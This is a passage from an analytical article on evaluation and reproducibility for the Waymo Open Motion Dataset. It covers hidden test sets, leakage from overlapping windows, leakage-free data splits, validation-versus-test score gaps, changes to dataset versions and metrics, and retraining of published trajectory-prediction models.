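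The secrecy of the test set also depends on Waymo. Its researchers publish forecasting models and compare them on the leaderboard. The rules bar employees from winning prizes but don't explain how Waymo keeps the withheld future trajectories from the people who build those models. Outsiders have to trust Waymo on this point, though the missing explanation isn't evidence of misuse.

### What hiding the answers cannot prevent

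Withholding the futures stops teams from training on them, apart from the small overlap between windows. It also prevents unlimited tuning on the test set, since a team can't compute a test score on its own after every change. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* cites a 2026 study by Koleiev and others in which a single model deliberately tuned on the test data reached the top ranks of leaderboards for predicting how drugs behave in the body.

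But the test inputs are public, so a team could in principle adapt its model to the maps and traffic of the test scenes without seeing the answers. Roelofs and colleagues note the same weakness in Kaggle's private test sets, though they assume it had little effect.

Hiding the answers also doesn't prevent the same streets from appearing in both the training and the test data. Other driving datasets share this problem. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023), a study of models that draw maps, found that about 85% of the test samples in nuScenes and 42% of those in Argoverse 2 were within 5 metres of a training sample.

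The server also can't prevent selective reporting. A team can submit several models and report only the best one. Readers can't tell from the leaderboard how many attempts came before a result, because it shows only the top 100 entries and a new upload replaces an earlier one with the same name. A team can also emphasise whichever metric favours its model. The submission limit leaves teams fewer results to choose from, but it doesn't require them to report the failures.

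The server can't detect undisclosed training data either. A company with its own driving logs could train on them and upload predictions that look like any others. Waymo required entrants in the end-to-end driving contest to disclose their data sources and training details. It didn't require this for interaction prediction, where outside data are mostly forbidden and disclosure would help show whether teams had complied.

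Waymo checked for such violations mainly by reviewing reports, which it required only from the three finalists in each contest. It could disqualify a team whose report suggested cheating. In 2026, Waymo is accepting entries without holding a contest, so there are no finalists' reports to review.

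## What do researchers test on when the official answers are withheld?

Researchers who want to score a forecast without Waymo's server need recorded futures, and Waymo publishes those only for the training and validation data. They therefore set some of that data aside as a *local test set*. Some ways of doing this let information about the test cases reach the model.

### Who needs labelled test data

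The evaluation server takes up to six paths per agent and returns average scores. Many studies ask questions that those averages can't answer.

Research on uncertainty is one example. *Multi-Agent Reachability Calibration with Conformal Prediction* (2023) presents a method that predicts a region where each agent should be, and checks whether the agent's true position falls inside it at least 95% of the time. Waymo's submission format doesn't accept regions. The paper also tests a planner in the Nocturne simulator, where the planner steers one car and all other agents repeat their recorded movements. It counts collisions and compares the distance the car kept from other agents with the distance in the original drive. Both measurements need the full recording.

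Robustness tests can depend on extra labels. The CausalAgents labels, which mark the agents that influence the recording car, exist only for the validation segments.

Some experiments use the answers as input. Seff and colleagues gave MotionLM the true future path of one agent in an interacting pair and had it predict the other's. On the interactive validation set, soft mAP was 0.395 without that path, 0.410 when the model received it step by step, as it would in real time, and 0.427 when the model received it all at once. Outsiders can't run this experiment on the test windows, because the path is part of the withheld future.

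Other researchers have too many models to score on the test set. In an *ablation*, researchers change or remove one part of a model at a time to find out what that part contributes. Knoche and colleagues scored each of their nine DONUT variants with three ways of choosing the six paths. At three submissions every 30 days, getting those 27 results from the test set would have taken 270 days.

A few measurements require only a model's predictions, not the official answers. For example, Seff and colleagues checked how often the paths predicted for two agents collide with each other. They obtained test set predictions from the developers of three other models and compared them with their own.

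### Four sources of test data

The simplest local test set is the whole validation set. Knoche and colleagues ran their ablations on all of its roughly 44,000 windows and used the hidden test set, with about 45,000, to compare their final model with other teams' models. *Enhanced Motion Forecasting with Plug-and-Play Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) has one table for "WOMD validation set performance" (WOMD is the Waymo Open Motion Dataset) and another for a "hardest subset". The full validation set is the same for everyone, so other researchers can use it without further information. To repeat a test on the hardest subset, they would need the rule for choosing it or a list of its windows.

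Some researchers divide the validation set. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, 2026) presents software that estimates from images whether a vehicle is meeting safety conditions, such as having kept its distance over the past few seconds. The researchers drew "disjoint random subsets" from the interactive validation set, using 1,066 scenarios for calibration and 567 for testing.

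Their calibration uses *conformal prediction*, which turns past errors into a safety margin. For a 90% guarantee, the program measures its error on each of the n calibration cases, sorts the errors from smallest to largest, and uses the one at position (n + 1) × 0.9, rounded up, as the margin. With 1,066 cases, that is the 961st error. If new cases are like the calibration cases, this margin will be large enough at least 90% of the time.

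In *ControlledShifts*, Navarro and colleagues also seem to have split the validation set, but for training as well as tuning and testing. They used about 45,000 scenes, roughly as many as the validation set contains, and the labels of causal agents they used cover only that set.

A third source is the training set. *Context-based Motion Retrieval using Open Vocabulary Methods for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a paper on finding driving scenes from a written description, assigns sequences "beginning with frames 1–6" to a new training subset and those beginning with 7–9 to a validation subset. The numbers probably refer to the first digit of each sequence's name. The paper uses Waymo's validation set as its test set because Waymo provides no annotations for the official one. It may have used Waymo's Perception Dataset rather than the motion data, but the same method would work for both.

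Researchers in other fields face the same problem. *ALRA* (2026), a paper on training language models to imitate larger ones, always uses the official test set if its labels are usable and the public validation set otherwise. For two collections of questions, HellaSwag and PIQA, it tests on the validation sets (10,042 and 1,838 questions) and runs its other analyses on the training sets (39,905 and 16,113). It describes each set "by the role it plays" and doesn't call a validation set an official test set.

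Finally, researchers can cut new windows from the 20-second training segments. The manual for SMARTS, a driving simulator, recommends these files on its *Waymo* page because they contain the "full traffic capture" for each scenario. They also suit studies that need more than one second of past motion. *Differentiable Integrated Motion Prediction and Planning with Learnable Cost Function* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) uses windows cut to two seconds of past and five of future.

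The four sources differ in how well they separate test cases from the data used to develop the model. Waymo's official split keeps all recordings from one car on one day in the same set, so the training and validation sets never share a car's recordings from the same day. A test set taken from the training data can include recordings from the same car and day as those left for training.

| Source of the local test set | Shares drives with the training data? | Used for tuning as well? |
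|---|---|---|
| Whole validation set | No | Usually, unless the team tunes on other data |
| Part of the validation set | No, if the model trains only on the official training set | Not if another part serves for tuning |
| Part of the training set | Probably | Not if another part serves for tuning |
| New windows from 20-second training segments | Probably | Not if another part serves for tuning |

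These papers also differ in how easily others could rebuild their test sets. Other researchers can use the whole validation set without a list of segments, and they can repeat a rule based on the first digit of a name from its description. To rebuild a random subset, they need either a list of the chosen segments or the *seed*, the starting number that makes a random draw repeatable, along with the code that used it. Huang and colleagues give neither in their description of the data, though they did publish their code. The phrase "disjoint random subsets" also doesn't give enough information to rebuild the subsets.

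### When one set both selects and scores a model

Huang and colleagues used a local test set to evaluate a system that predicts the movements of nearby agents and plans the recording car's path at the same time. Waymo's server could not have scored it, because the system needs two seconds of past motion and the test windows have only one. The researchers also wanted to compare the system's plan with the path the car actually took, and to count collisions between the plan and other agents' recorded paths.

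They picked 100 of the dataset's 1,000 files at random, which contained 10,156 segments. They then moved a seven-second window along each 20-second segment in one-second steps, producing 14 windows per segment. They trained on 80% of the segments (113,622 windows) and used the other 20% (28,396 windows) for both "validation and open-loop testing".

Huang and colleagues divided the data by segment rather than by window, which is an important strength. Neighbouring windows share six of their seven seconds, so if they had divided the windows at random, nearly every test window would have had a close copy in the training data.

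However, a random 20% of the segments probably includes some from the same drives as the other 80%. Huang and colleagues note that the scenes are stored in random order, so segments that one car recorded on one day are probably scattered over many files.

The figure of 10,156 segments is also puzzling. Waymo publishes 20-second segments only for the training set, which should have about 72,000, and a tenth of that is about 7,200. There may be a simple explanation, but without a list of segments, outsiders can't tell which scenes the study used.

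The larger weakness is that a single set had two jobs. Suppose a team saves its model after each of 20 rounds of training, the number that Huang and colleagues used, and keeps the version with the lowest collision rate on the held-out windows. Suppose also that all 20 versions really collide in 2% of cases. The 28,396 windows come from only about 2,030 segments. If the windows of a segment succeed or fail together, the standard error of each measured rate is

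√(0.02 × 0.98 / 2,030) ≈ 0.003

On average, the lowest of 20 independent measurements is 1.87 standard errors below the true value. The team would therefore report a collision rate of about 1.4% instead of 2%, even though the version it chose is no better than the others.

Versions from one training run mostly fail on the same scenes, so the real bias would be smaller. If the correlation between their errors were 0.9, the bias would be multiplied by √(1 − 0.9), or about 0.32, and the team would report about 1.8%. The bias would grow again if the team also used the same windows to choose the network's size, the training losses and how to prepare the data.

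Huang and colleagues' results may still be correct despite this bias. Its size depends on how many decisions they based on the held-out windows, and it can't account for a large lead over another method. It matters most in close comparisons, especially if the researchers tuned their own method more than its rivals. Huang and colleagues trained their plain imitation-learning baseline on the same data and with the same settings as their own system, but their system would still have had an advantage if they had chosen those settings to suit it.

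The researchers could easily have avoided using the same 2,030 held-out segments for both tuning and final testing. Half would have been enough for tuning, leaving about 1,015 for a single final test. The standard error of the final score would have been about 40% larger, but the score would have had no selection bias.

### How a random division of windows leaks

Dividing windows at random does the most damage in the training set, where Waymo cuts seven windows from each segment.

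In the training window that starts at 5 seconds, the current moment is at 6.0 seconds, and a model has to predict the agents' positions from 6.1 to 14.0 seconds. The window that starts at 6 seconds runs to 15.0. If the first window goes into the local test set and the second into the training data, the model trains on a recording that contains all 80 positions it will later have to predict.

If a team put a random 20% of the training windows into a local test set, nearly every test window would share some of its recording with the remaining training data. Each window overlaps at least five others from its segment, and the chance that all of them would also be in the test set is at most 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%.

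The problem is milder in the validation set, because the tuning part affects only the team's choices, not the model's weights. Each segment has three standard windows, and the middle one overlaps the other two, which don't overlap each other. If a team randomly splits the windows into a tuning half and a local test half, the first and last windows each have a 50% chance of overlapping a window in the other half, and the middle one has a 75% chance. On average, 58% of the local test windows overlap a tuning window.

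In the interactive validation set, all three windows overlap, so the figure is 75%. They also show the same encounter between the same two agents, so a model that gets one right will often get the others right.

Hoxha and colleagues drew their calibration and test subsets from this set. The share of test scenarios that come from the same segment as a calibration scenario depends on how they chose the windows. It is about 5% if they drew 1,633 windows at random from all of the roughly 44,000, and about 88% if they drew them from a small part of the set that contained complete segments.

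Even then, their test would be valid in one sense, because a random draw makes the two subsets interchangeable, so a margin calibrated on one should hold for the other. But users of such software care about traffic it has never encountered. If most test scenarios come from the same segments as the calibration scenarios, the test provides little evidence of how reliable the margin is on new segments.

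### A division that doesn't leak

The remedy is to divide the recordings among the splits before looking at windows. *Comparing Apples and Oranges* (2017), a paper on detecting people in farmland, kept each set of recordings in its dataset "intact, assigned entirely to one split". It made the training set about twice as large as each of the other two and left the test set unused until all tuning was complete.

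For Waymo's data, a team could proceed as follows:

1. **Group the windows by segment.** All windows cut from one 20-second recording form one group.
2. **Merge groups from the same drive, if possible.** Segments that one car recorded on one day should stay together.
3. **Give each group a fixed name.** The alphabetically first identifier among its windows will do.
4. **Hash the name to a number from 0 to 99.** Groups below 50 go into the tuning part and the rest into the local test set. A different threshold gives a different ratio.
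5. **Tune on the first part only.** This includes choosing the stopping point for training, the path selection rule and any safety margin.
6. **Score the final model once on the second part.** If the result leads to further changes, the second part has become tuning data, and the team should say so.
7. **Publish the identifiers of both parts.** The list should include the version of the dataset and the code that made the division.

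Hashing is better than a random draw here because the result doesn't depend on the order of the files or on the software's random number generator. A group also stays in the same subset if the team later adds or removes other groups.

Publishing the list of identifiers should not be a legal problem. Waymo's licence allows researchers to publish small extracts of the data for illustration, and to share copies and modified versions with anyone who has registered and accepted the terms. A team unsure whether a long list counts as a small extract could instead share it with registered users.

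The first two steps are the difficult ones, because windows that belong together aren't explicitly labeled in Waymo's files. According to Waymo's description of the data, each scenario has a unique identifier and its timestamps start at zero. For the 20-second segments, a team needs only that identifier, and SMARTS includes a tool that lists the identifiers in each file. The identifier probably doesn't help with the 9.1-second windows. If every window has its own, that identifier doesn't show which segment the window came from, and the timestamps don't show where in the segment it began.

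Researchers could use the tracks to identify windows from the same recording. In the validation set, the last 41 samples of the window that starts at 0 seconds are the first 41 samples of the window that starts at 5. The two windows may have different coordinate origins, but the distance and direction an agent moves between samples don't depend on the origin. A program could therefore look for pairs of windows in which several moving agents make identical movements over 41 samples. Parked cars should be excluded because any two of them would match. The windows that start at 0 and 10 seconds share no samples, but each can be linked to the one that starts at 5. As a check, nearly all the resulting groups should contain three windows.

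Grouping by drive is harder because the published scenarios omit the recording date and the car's identity, which Waymo used to divide the dataset. Waymo's format description calls the map positions "global coordinates", but their origin changes from scene to scene, so a program would have to match segments by the shapes of the roads. Grouping segments with matching maps would usually keep together those that a car recorded one after another on the same street, but it would miss segments from other streets on the same drive and merge recordings from different days.

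A team can avoid most of this by setting aside a tenth of the 20-second training segments for tuning, training on the rest, and leaving the official validation set untouched until the final test. The scene retrieval paper does roughly this. The tuning segments may share drives with the training segments, which would make the tuning scores too optimistic. But the official validation set shares no drives with either, because Waymo's own split separates them.

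This arrangement also keeps the test set large, which is important for rare manoeuvres. By the earlier estimate, the validation set may contain only about 23 cyclists making left U-turns. Halving the set would leave 11 or 12 and raise the standard error of their average precision from about 0.10 to 0.15. Keeping the whole set requires giving up a tenth of the training data, or about 7,200 segments.

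### How well does the validation set stand in for the test set?

The LSTM's identical vehicle error on both sets in 2021 suggests that they are about equally difficult. Ettinger and colleagues also give results for pedestrians, cyclists and the constant-velocity forecast, which allow a fuller check. The table gives the validation result first and the test result second, all at eight seconds:

| | Vehicles | Pedestrians | Cyclists |
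|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity, minADE | 11.0 m, 11.0 m | 1.55 m, 1.58 m | 4.17 m, 4.12 m |
| LSTM, minADE | 1.34 m, 1.34 m | 0.63 m, 0.64 m | 1.26 m, 1.29 m |
| LSTM, miss rate | 25%, 24% | 13%, 13% | 29%, 28% |
| LSTM, mAP | 0.23, 0.24 | 0.23, 0.22 | 0.21, 0.20 |

The constant-velocity forecast is the most useful comparison because it has no settings to tune, so any difference in its score between the validation and test sets must come from the scenes. Its error differs by 2% or less for each type of agent, and the LSTM's differs by less than 3%. The LSTM's vehicle results are the same or slightly better on the test set. There is no sign that the researchers had fitted the LSTM to the validation set.

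The interactive validation and test sets match less well for pedestrians. For pairs that include a pedestrian, the constant-velocity error was 3.62 metres on the validation set and 4.56 metres on the test set, a difference of 26%. The LSTM's error was instead lower on the test set, at 2.47 metres compared with 2.73. One possible reason is that the sample was very small. The seven pedestrian miss rates that Ettinger and colleagues give for the interactive validation set are all 86%, 93% or 100%, which match 12, 13 and 14 out of 14 after rounding. Vehicle-pedestrian pairs make up 14.9% of that set, which should be thousands of windows, so it is unclear why so few would have counted. Until someone repeats the comparison with a current model, a validation score for interacting pedestrians is weak evidence of the test score.

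A simple LSTM from 2021 was also unlikely to be heavily tuned. Later models offer a harder test, since their developers had more reason and more time to adjust them to the validation set:

| Model | Metric | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kraken (2021 entry) | mAP | 0.365 | 0.365 |
| MTR (2022) | mAP | 0.415 | 0.413 |
| MTR (2022) | minFDE | 1.24 m | 1.22 m |
| DONUT-NLL (2026), paths chosen for soft mAP | soft mAP | 0.510 | 0.502 |
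| | mAP | 0.507 | 0.499 |
| | miss rate | 8.8% | 9.0% |
| | minFDE | 1.30 m | 1.33 m |
| DONUT-NLL (2026), paths chosen for minFDE | soft mAP | 0.169 | 0.165 |
| | mAP | 0.115 | 0.114 |
| | miss rate | 11.7% | 12.0% |
| | minFDE | 1.01 m | 1.03 m |

Kraken and MTR did about as well on the test set as on the validation set. DONUT-NLL did 1% to 3% worse on the test set on all eight measurements. This is consistent with mild overfitting, but the eight measurements are not independent evidence, because they come from one model and one pair of datasets.

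The chosen model's soft mAP fell by 0.0083 from the validation set to the test set, and the choice between nine variants can explain only a little of that drop. On the validation set, the chosen variant scored 0.0019 above the runner-up and 0.0048 above the third-placed model trained with the same loss. If luck in choosing the variant had caused the whole drop, the chosen model's true score would have been lower than the validation scores of the other two. Decisions that affected all nine variants, such as how to simplify the map, could have contributed more.

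Chance could also explain the 0.0024 rise in miss rate. If each set had 100,000 independent agents, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.0013, and the rise would be close to the usual threshold for statistical significance. If all agents in a segment succeeded or failed together, the standard error would be about 0.0033, and the rise would be well within the range of chance. The true standard error lies between these two values, and results from a single model aren't enough to determine whether the rise is due to chance.

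For most purposes, the standard validation set is a good substitute for the hidden test set. But leaderboard scores are so close together that a model could appear to rank several places higher if a paper compares its validation score with other models' test scores.

Pairs like these are hard to find because many papers use different versions of a model for the two sets. Zhou and colleagues use the standard training, validation and test sets for marginal prediction. But their ablation reaches a soft mAP of 0.423 on the validation set, while the single ModeSeq model on the leaderboard has 0.449. A model is unlikely to improve that much on unseen data, so the two figures must come from different versions. Seff and colleagues report that paths predicted by the joint version of MotionLM collided in 2.9% of cases on the interactive validation set and 2.6% on the interactive test set, but they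 may have combined a different number of models for each set.

### Training on the validation data

Waymo's rules for the 2025 contests allow entrants to train models on the labels of both the training and validation sets. This is sensible for a contest, because the validation set adds 21% more segments and a team that has finished tuning no longer needs to keep the two sets separate.

But if a model has trained on the validation windows, its score on them partly measures memorization and no longer shows how well the model would do on new traffic. The same is true of any local test set taken from the validation data. The team can still quote the validation score of an earlier version that trained only on the training set, as long as it makes clear that the score came from different weights.

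Training on the validation data also complicates the comparison between validation and test scores. Suppose a model loses 0.008 in soft mAP on the test set because its developers overfitted the validation set, then gains 0.008 from retraining on the training and validation sets together. The two published scores would be equal, and readers would wrongly conclude there had been no overfitting. Knoche and colleagues describe about 487,000 training windows and a separate validation set, so they probably didn't train DONUT-NLL on the validation data. Teams that enter the interaction contest don't have to state whether they trained on the validation set.

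The problem can spread through published models. Waymo's licence lets researchers share trained weights for non-commercial use, and the contest rules let entrants build on any public pretrained model. If a team downloads weights that another group trained on both the training and validation sets, then trains them further on the training set alone, its validation score will still be contaminated. Teams can rule this out only if the people who publish the weights say which windows they used.

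## Can published results be reproduced and compared across years?

Outsiders can check most of what a paper reports about Waymo's validation data, but they can't recompute a test score. Scores from different years are also hard to compare, because Waymo has changed both the data and the scoring since 2021.

### Rerunning, retraining and rechecking

| Check | What an outsider needs | What is possible without the test answers |
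|---|---|---|
| Rerun the original model | Its code and trained weights | Full scoring on the validation set; predictions but no score on the test set |
| Retrain the model | Its code or a complete description, and enough computing power | The same |
| Recheck a reported test score | The weights or the original prediction file | Nothing, unless Waymo scores the file again |

Rerunning a model with its published weights should match the published validation score almost exactly. Retraining the model shows whether other people can build an equally good one from what the team published, but training starts from random weights, so small differences in score are normal.

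A leaderboard entry shows that Waymo computed the score for a file uploaded under a given name, but not that the model in the paper produced the file. If a team has published its weights, an outsider could use them to generate new predictions and upload those. If all the metrics matched the original entry to four decimal places, the published weights would almost certainly be the ones used for it.

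This would use up one of the outsider's three monthly test submissions, and it might break the contest rules. Under the 2025 rules, entrants must own what they submit or have the right to license it to Waymo, including for commercial purposes. Someone who downloaded another team's weights for research may not have that right.

### Six versions of the data

The motion dataset has had the same name and the same number of segments since 2021, but Waymo has released it in six versions:

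| Version | Date | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | March 2021 | First release |
| 1.1 | August 2021 | Lane connections, neighbouring lanes and lane boundaries |
| 1.2.0 | March 2023 | Lidar for the first second, driveways, and fuller maps in the tf.Example format |
| 1.2.1 | March 2024 | Camera data in numerical form |
| 1.3.0 | October 2024 | Better timing of the traffic light data |
| 1.3.1 | October 2025 | Routes that the recording car could take |

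Most of these changes are additions that a model can ignore, but two altered inputs that models already used. Before version 1.2.0, the tf.Example files covered less of the map than the dataset's other file format. Waymo then raised the limit to 30,000 map points per window and spaced them one metre apart. Two teams could therefore have trained the same model on different amounts of map data while using nominally the same dataset.

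The other change is the traffic light timing in version 1.3.0. When Waymo released that version, it said that the motion prediction leaderboards were still based on version 1.2 and that a new leaderboard would follow. The note is still on the download page, below the announcement of version 1.3.1. A team that trains on the newest data may therefore be tested on data with different traffic light timing. The effect is probably small, since traffic lights added little to the LSTM's forecasts in 2021, but nobody seems to have measured it.

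The route data in version 1.3.1 could matter more for some studies. It marks whether each possible path is "on route" for the recording car. If this reflects where the car was heading, it shows which way the car will turn at a junction. A model that uses it can't be fairly compared with older models at predicting the recording car's path.

### From mAP to soft mAP

In 2021 Waymo ranked entries by mAP. In March 2022 it added soft mAP, which, unlike mAP, doesn't penalise duplicate correct paths. Waymo notes on the 2023 leaderboard that entries submitted before 9 March 2022 have no soft mAP score, so visitors have to switch to mAP to see old and new entries in one ranking.

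There is no fixed conversion between mAP and soft mAP, because the difference depends on how many duplicates a model produces. *ControlMTR* lists test results in which soft mAP is higher than mAP by 0.006 for one model, 0.009 for MTR and 0.017 for a version of MTR that uses a language model. The gap for DONUT-NLL is 0.003 when its paths are chosen for soft mAP and 0.051 when they are chosen for minFDE. MultiPath++ had an mAP of 0.401 in 2021, so its soft mAP would probably have been between 0.40 and 0.42. Waymo would have to score the original file again to find the actual figure.

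### The 2024 revision of the behaviour buckets

In March 2024 Waymo changed the program that sorts agents into behaviour buckets. The company describes the effect on mAP as "marginal". It opened a new leaderboard and left the old scores unchanged.

Such a revision can change a model's score even if its predictions stay the same. Suppose Waymo moves a cyclist from the left-turn bucket to the left U-turn bucket. The cyclist would then count toward a different average, and if the U-turn bucket holds only about 23 cases, one cyclist can noticeably change the result.

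No one appears to have published scores for the same predictions under both the old and the new scoring program. The nearest substitute is a model with results from both periods. *ControlMTR* gives its own scores for 2023 and 2024. Two other models have old scores in *ControlMTR* and newer ones in *RMP-YOLO* (2024), a paper on forecasting when some of the past motion is missing.

| Model and data | Soft mAP, earlier | Soft mAP, later | minADE, earlier | minADE, later |
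|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTR, test | 0.422 | 0.440 | 0.605 m | 0.596 m |
| LLM-Augmented-MTR, test | 0.420 | 0.442 | 0.618 m | 0.599 m |
| ControlMTR, test | 0.444 | 0.457 | 0.590 m | 0.590 m |
| ControlMTR, validation | 0.437 | 0.458 | 0.590 m | 0.593 m |

The buckets do not affect minADE, so identical predictions would have identical distance errors. The errors differ in every row, although ControlMTR's test result differs only in the fourth decimal place. The predictions must therefore have changed too. The first two models had clearly smaller distance errors in the later results, so some of their gain in soft mAP probably comes from better forecasts.

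ControlMTR is the better guide because its distance errors hardly changed. Its soft mAP rose by 0.014 on the test set and 0.021 on the validation set. But the team may have selected its six paths differently, which can raise soft mAP with little effect on minADE.

One result suggests that the revision had a smaller effect. MTR's mAP on the validation set was originally 0.416, and Knoche and colleagues reported 0.415 in 2026. If the revision had added 0.01 or 0.02, their figure should have been higher, unless they used an older version of the scoring program. Scoring one set of validation predictions from MTR's public code with both versions would settle the question.

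An effect of 0.01 or 0.02 would be large compared with the gaps on the leaderboard. For example, *RMP-YOLO*'s table lists MTR's newer soft mAP of 0.4403 next to 0.4410 for MTR++, a later model from the same team. All six of the MTR++ figures are identical to those in *ControlMTR*'s table of older results, where MTR++ leads MTR by 0.019 rather than 0.0007. *RMP-YOLO* does mark the contest year, but a reader who looks only at the scores would wrongly conclude that the team had made almost no progress.

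Waymo has also changed the scoring program since the current leaderboard opened. In March 2025 it corrected how the motion metrics handled a box's heading in a few unusual cases. A paper that reports validation scores should therefore name the versions of both the scoring program and the data.

### What entrants have to disclose

Ordinary entrants disclose little. For example, the leaderboard's public page for *MTR++*, by Shi, Jiang and colleagues, has the authors' names, two sentences about the method and a link to the code of the earlier MTR. Since April 2024, the server has rejected prediction files that don't include some information about how the team produced them.

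Waymo required the three finalists in each 2025 contest to write a public report of one to four pages with enough detail "to allow for reproducibility" of their entry. It planned to notify finalists on about 24 May, wanted the reports by 31 May, and planned to review them on about 2 June. It could remove an entry if the report was too vague. The rules describe a review of the document only, so a report could pass even if nobody had tried to rebuild the model from it. They also don't require finalists to publish their code or weights.

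Four pages can be enough to make a result reproducible if the model builds on one whose code is public. *ControlMTR* gives its learning rate, batch size, number of training rounds and schedule in a single paragraph and refers readers to MTR for everything else. A paper on a new design has to fit those other details into the same four pages.

Even a full-length paper can leave questions that only the code could answer. In *ControlMTR*'s test of its components, the MTR baseline has a minFDE of 1.3480 metres, about 10% worse than in the paper's main results. The miss rate in the same row is 0.1348, and the matching digits suggest a copying error. *ControlMTR* also states that this experiment used the "testing dataset", although scoring its five versions on the hidden test set would have used two months' allowance of submissions. A reader with the weights could check both points by running the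 models on the validation set.

### Which leading entries published their code?

Code release has been uneven. Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2022) promised to publish the code of their winning entry in the 2022 contest, and their *Motion Transformer (MTR)* repository is now public. *ControlMTR* and many other models build on MTR, and the public code let Knoche and colleagues apply their new path selection to it four years later.

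However, the repository is the official implementation of the team's conference paper, which describes a single model, while the contest entry was an ensemble of seven. To rebuild the entry, someone would need to train all seven models and know exactly how the team combined them.

Other strong models are harder to rebuild. Wayformer's developers have not released its code, according to Feng and colleagues. But *RetroMotion* (2025), a paper on joint prediction, comes with a public code repository. For the 2025 interaction contest, Waymo hosts the reports of the two leading teams, Zhou, Hu and colleagues' *Parallel ModeSeq* (2025) and Sun, Yue and colleagues' *IMPACT* (2025). *Parallel ModeSeq* describes the winning method, which needs neither an ensemble nor a separate step for selecting paths. It should be easier to reproduce because it has fewer settings to get right.

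### What happened when others retrained the models

The shared framework UniTraj offers the clearest comparison on Waymo's data. Feng and colleagues used it to retrain MTR with Waymo's standard one second of past motion and eight seconds of future motion, then scored the model on the validation set with the official tool.

| Average over the three types of agent | Original MTR | Retrained in UniTraj |
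|---|---|---|
| mAP | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| minADE | 0.60 m | 0.62 m |
| minFDE | 1.23 m | 1.24 m |
| Miss rate | 14% | 14% |

This reproduction succeeded, with every figure within about 3% of the original. Their version of Wayformer, rebuilt without the original code, was less successful. Its validation mAP was 0.26, against 0.41 for the original on the test set. The minFDE was nearly the same (1.15 and 1.13 metres), so the missing details probably concern how the model ranks or spaces its paths.

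The hidden test set made that problem harder to diagnose. Feng and colleagues had no published validation scores for Wayformer, so they had to compare their version with MTR instead. If a team publishes only test scores, anyone rebuilding its model has to submit predictions to the server to find out how close their results are to the original.

Retraining also takes a lot of computing power. In UniTraj, MTR takes about an hour per round of training on eight A100 graphics processors, compared with 15 minutes for Wayformer. At 30 to 35 rounds, the range in *ControlMTR*'s experiments, retraining MTR would take roughly 240 to 280 processor-hours, and retraining an ensemble of seven would take up to about 2,000.

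A shared framework removes many differences between research groups, but it can introduce others. In its main experiments, UniTraj uses two seconds of past motion, six seconds of future motion and only vehicles. It also counts a miss whenever the closest predicted path ends more than 2 metres from the true position, whatever the agent's speed. Under those settings, MTR misses 22% of vehicles in Waymo's data, compared with 16% under Waymo's settings. Such figures are easy to confuse because they share a model, dataset and metric name.

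Public code also helps readers resolve ordinary mistakes. Feng and colleagues give MTR's brier-minFDE as 2.37 in the text of their appendix, but as 2.12 or 2.13 in their tables. Since the framework and validation data are available, readers can run the experiment and see which is right.

A broader test suggests that failed reproductions are common. Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Ozone*, a platform for transport research, tried to reproduce five published trajectory prediction studies with the original code and data preparation. Two of the reproductions came within 5% of the published results. The other three were off by 8% to 22%, which the team attributes to undocumented data preparation steps.

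Zheng and colleagues then retrained the same five model designs on their own platform and report agreement within 3% for all of them. This result is hard to interpret. If undocumented preparation caused the original discrepancies, using a different standard preparation would not necessarily reproduce the published numbers. The agreement may instead be between repeated runs on the platform, which would show that the platform's results are consistent but not that the published ones were right. The sample is also very small, and Zheng and colleagues don't name the studies or say whether any used Waymo's data.

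Some researchers have given up on comparing their results with published ones. *MC-DeTra* (2026) presents a model that detects vehicles in Waymo's sensor data and forecasts their paths. It calls a fair comparison with similar models "not feasible", partly because the developers of the closest one, DeTra, released no code. The other models also use different detectors and types of agent, so each score covers a different set of road users. The paper therefore compares only versions of its own model, all started from the same weights. This is a sound way to measure what each component adds, but it doesn't show whether the model is better than others.

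### What the licence allows

Many entrants share less than Waymo's March 2025 licence allows. Researchers may publish trained weights if they include a prominent notice, the required attribution and a copy of the licence. Anyone who receives the weights must follow the same terms, including the ban on commercial use. Researchers may share the dataset itself only with registered users.

The permission to share models also covers "new datasets generated therefrom", which seems to include prediction files. If so, teams could publish their predictions for the test windows with their papers. Outsiders could then compare different models' predictions, even though they couldn't score them.

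Waymo treats benchmarking for a research paper as non-commercial, and likewise submitting results to MLPerf, a set of public benchmarks for machine-learning systems. But nobody may use the weights of a model trained on the dataset to operate a vehicle or in a commercial product. Waymo's examples of unacceptable use include a company putting such weights into a system intended for customers.

Two licence conditions could discourage companies from releasing models. Users have to agree not to bring intellectual property claims against Waymo over anything they develop with the dataset. If someone uses shared weights commercially, the licence also appears to end other recipients' rights and require them to delete their copies. A research group could in theory lose access to a model it was studying because someone else used it commercially.

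### What outsiders can't calculate

Many useful checks need results for each agent, or at least for each segment. Outsiders can run these checks on the validation set but not on the test set.

*ControlMTR* introduced a measure of how often predicted paths cross a road edge or a solid double line. The rate was 66% for MTR's 64 candidate paths and 39% for the paper's own model. Calculating it requires only the predictions and the map, and the researchers could get MTR's predictions by running the model. They could not have calculated it for an entry that exists only as a row on the leaderboard. A new accuracy metric would also require the test set's hidden answers.

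The *bootstrap* is the usual way to calculate error bars for a score as complicated as soft mAP. A program draws 15,500 segments at random from the 15,500 in the test set, allowing repeats, and calculates the score on this sample. It does this perhaps 1,000 times, and the spread of the scores shows how much the original score could vary by chance. Drawing whole segments instead of single agents accounts for the correlation between agents in the same scene. Without error bars, readers can't tell which small differences matter. In *RetroMotion*'s comparison of joint prediction models, for example, four models are within 0.01 mAP of one another.

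**Paired comparisons.** Suppose two models have miss rates of 12.0% and 11.7% on 100,000 agents. Whether this difference is convincing depends on how often the models fail on the same agents. If d is the number of agents that only one of the two models misses, and n is the total, the standard error of the difference is approximately

√d / n

This treats the agents as independent, which makes the standard errors too small, but it shows how much the missing information matters:

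| Agents that only one model misses | Standard error of the difference | The 0.3-point difference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.05 points | 5.5 |
| 10% | 0.10 points | 3.0 |
| 20% | 0.14 points | 2.1 |

In the first case, the model with the lower miss rate is almost certainly better, while in the last, the evidence that it is better is borderline. The leaderboard would show the same two miss rates in all three cases.

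Researchers who want to know how a model performs on subgroups, such as cyclists in crowded scenes or cars starting from a standstill, have to use the validation set.

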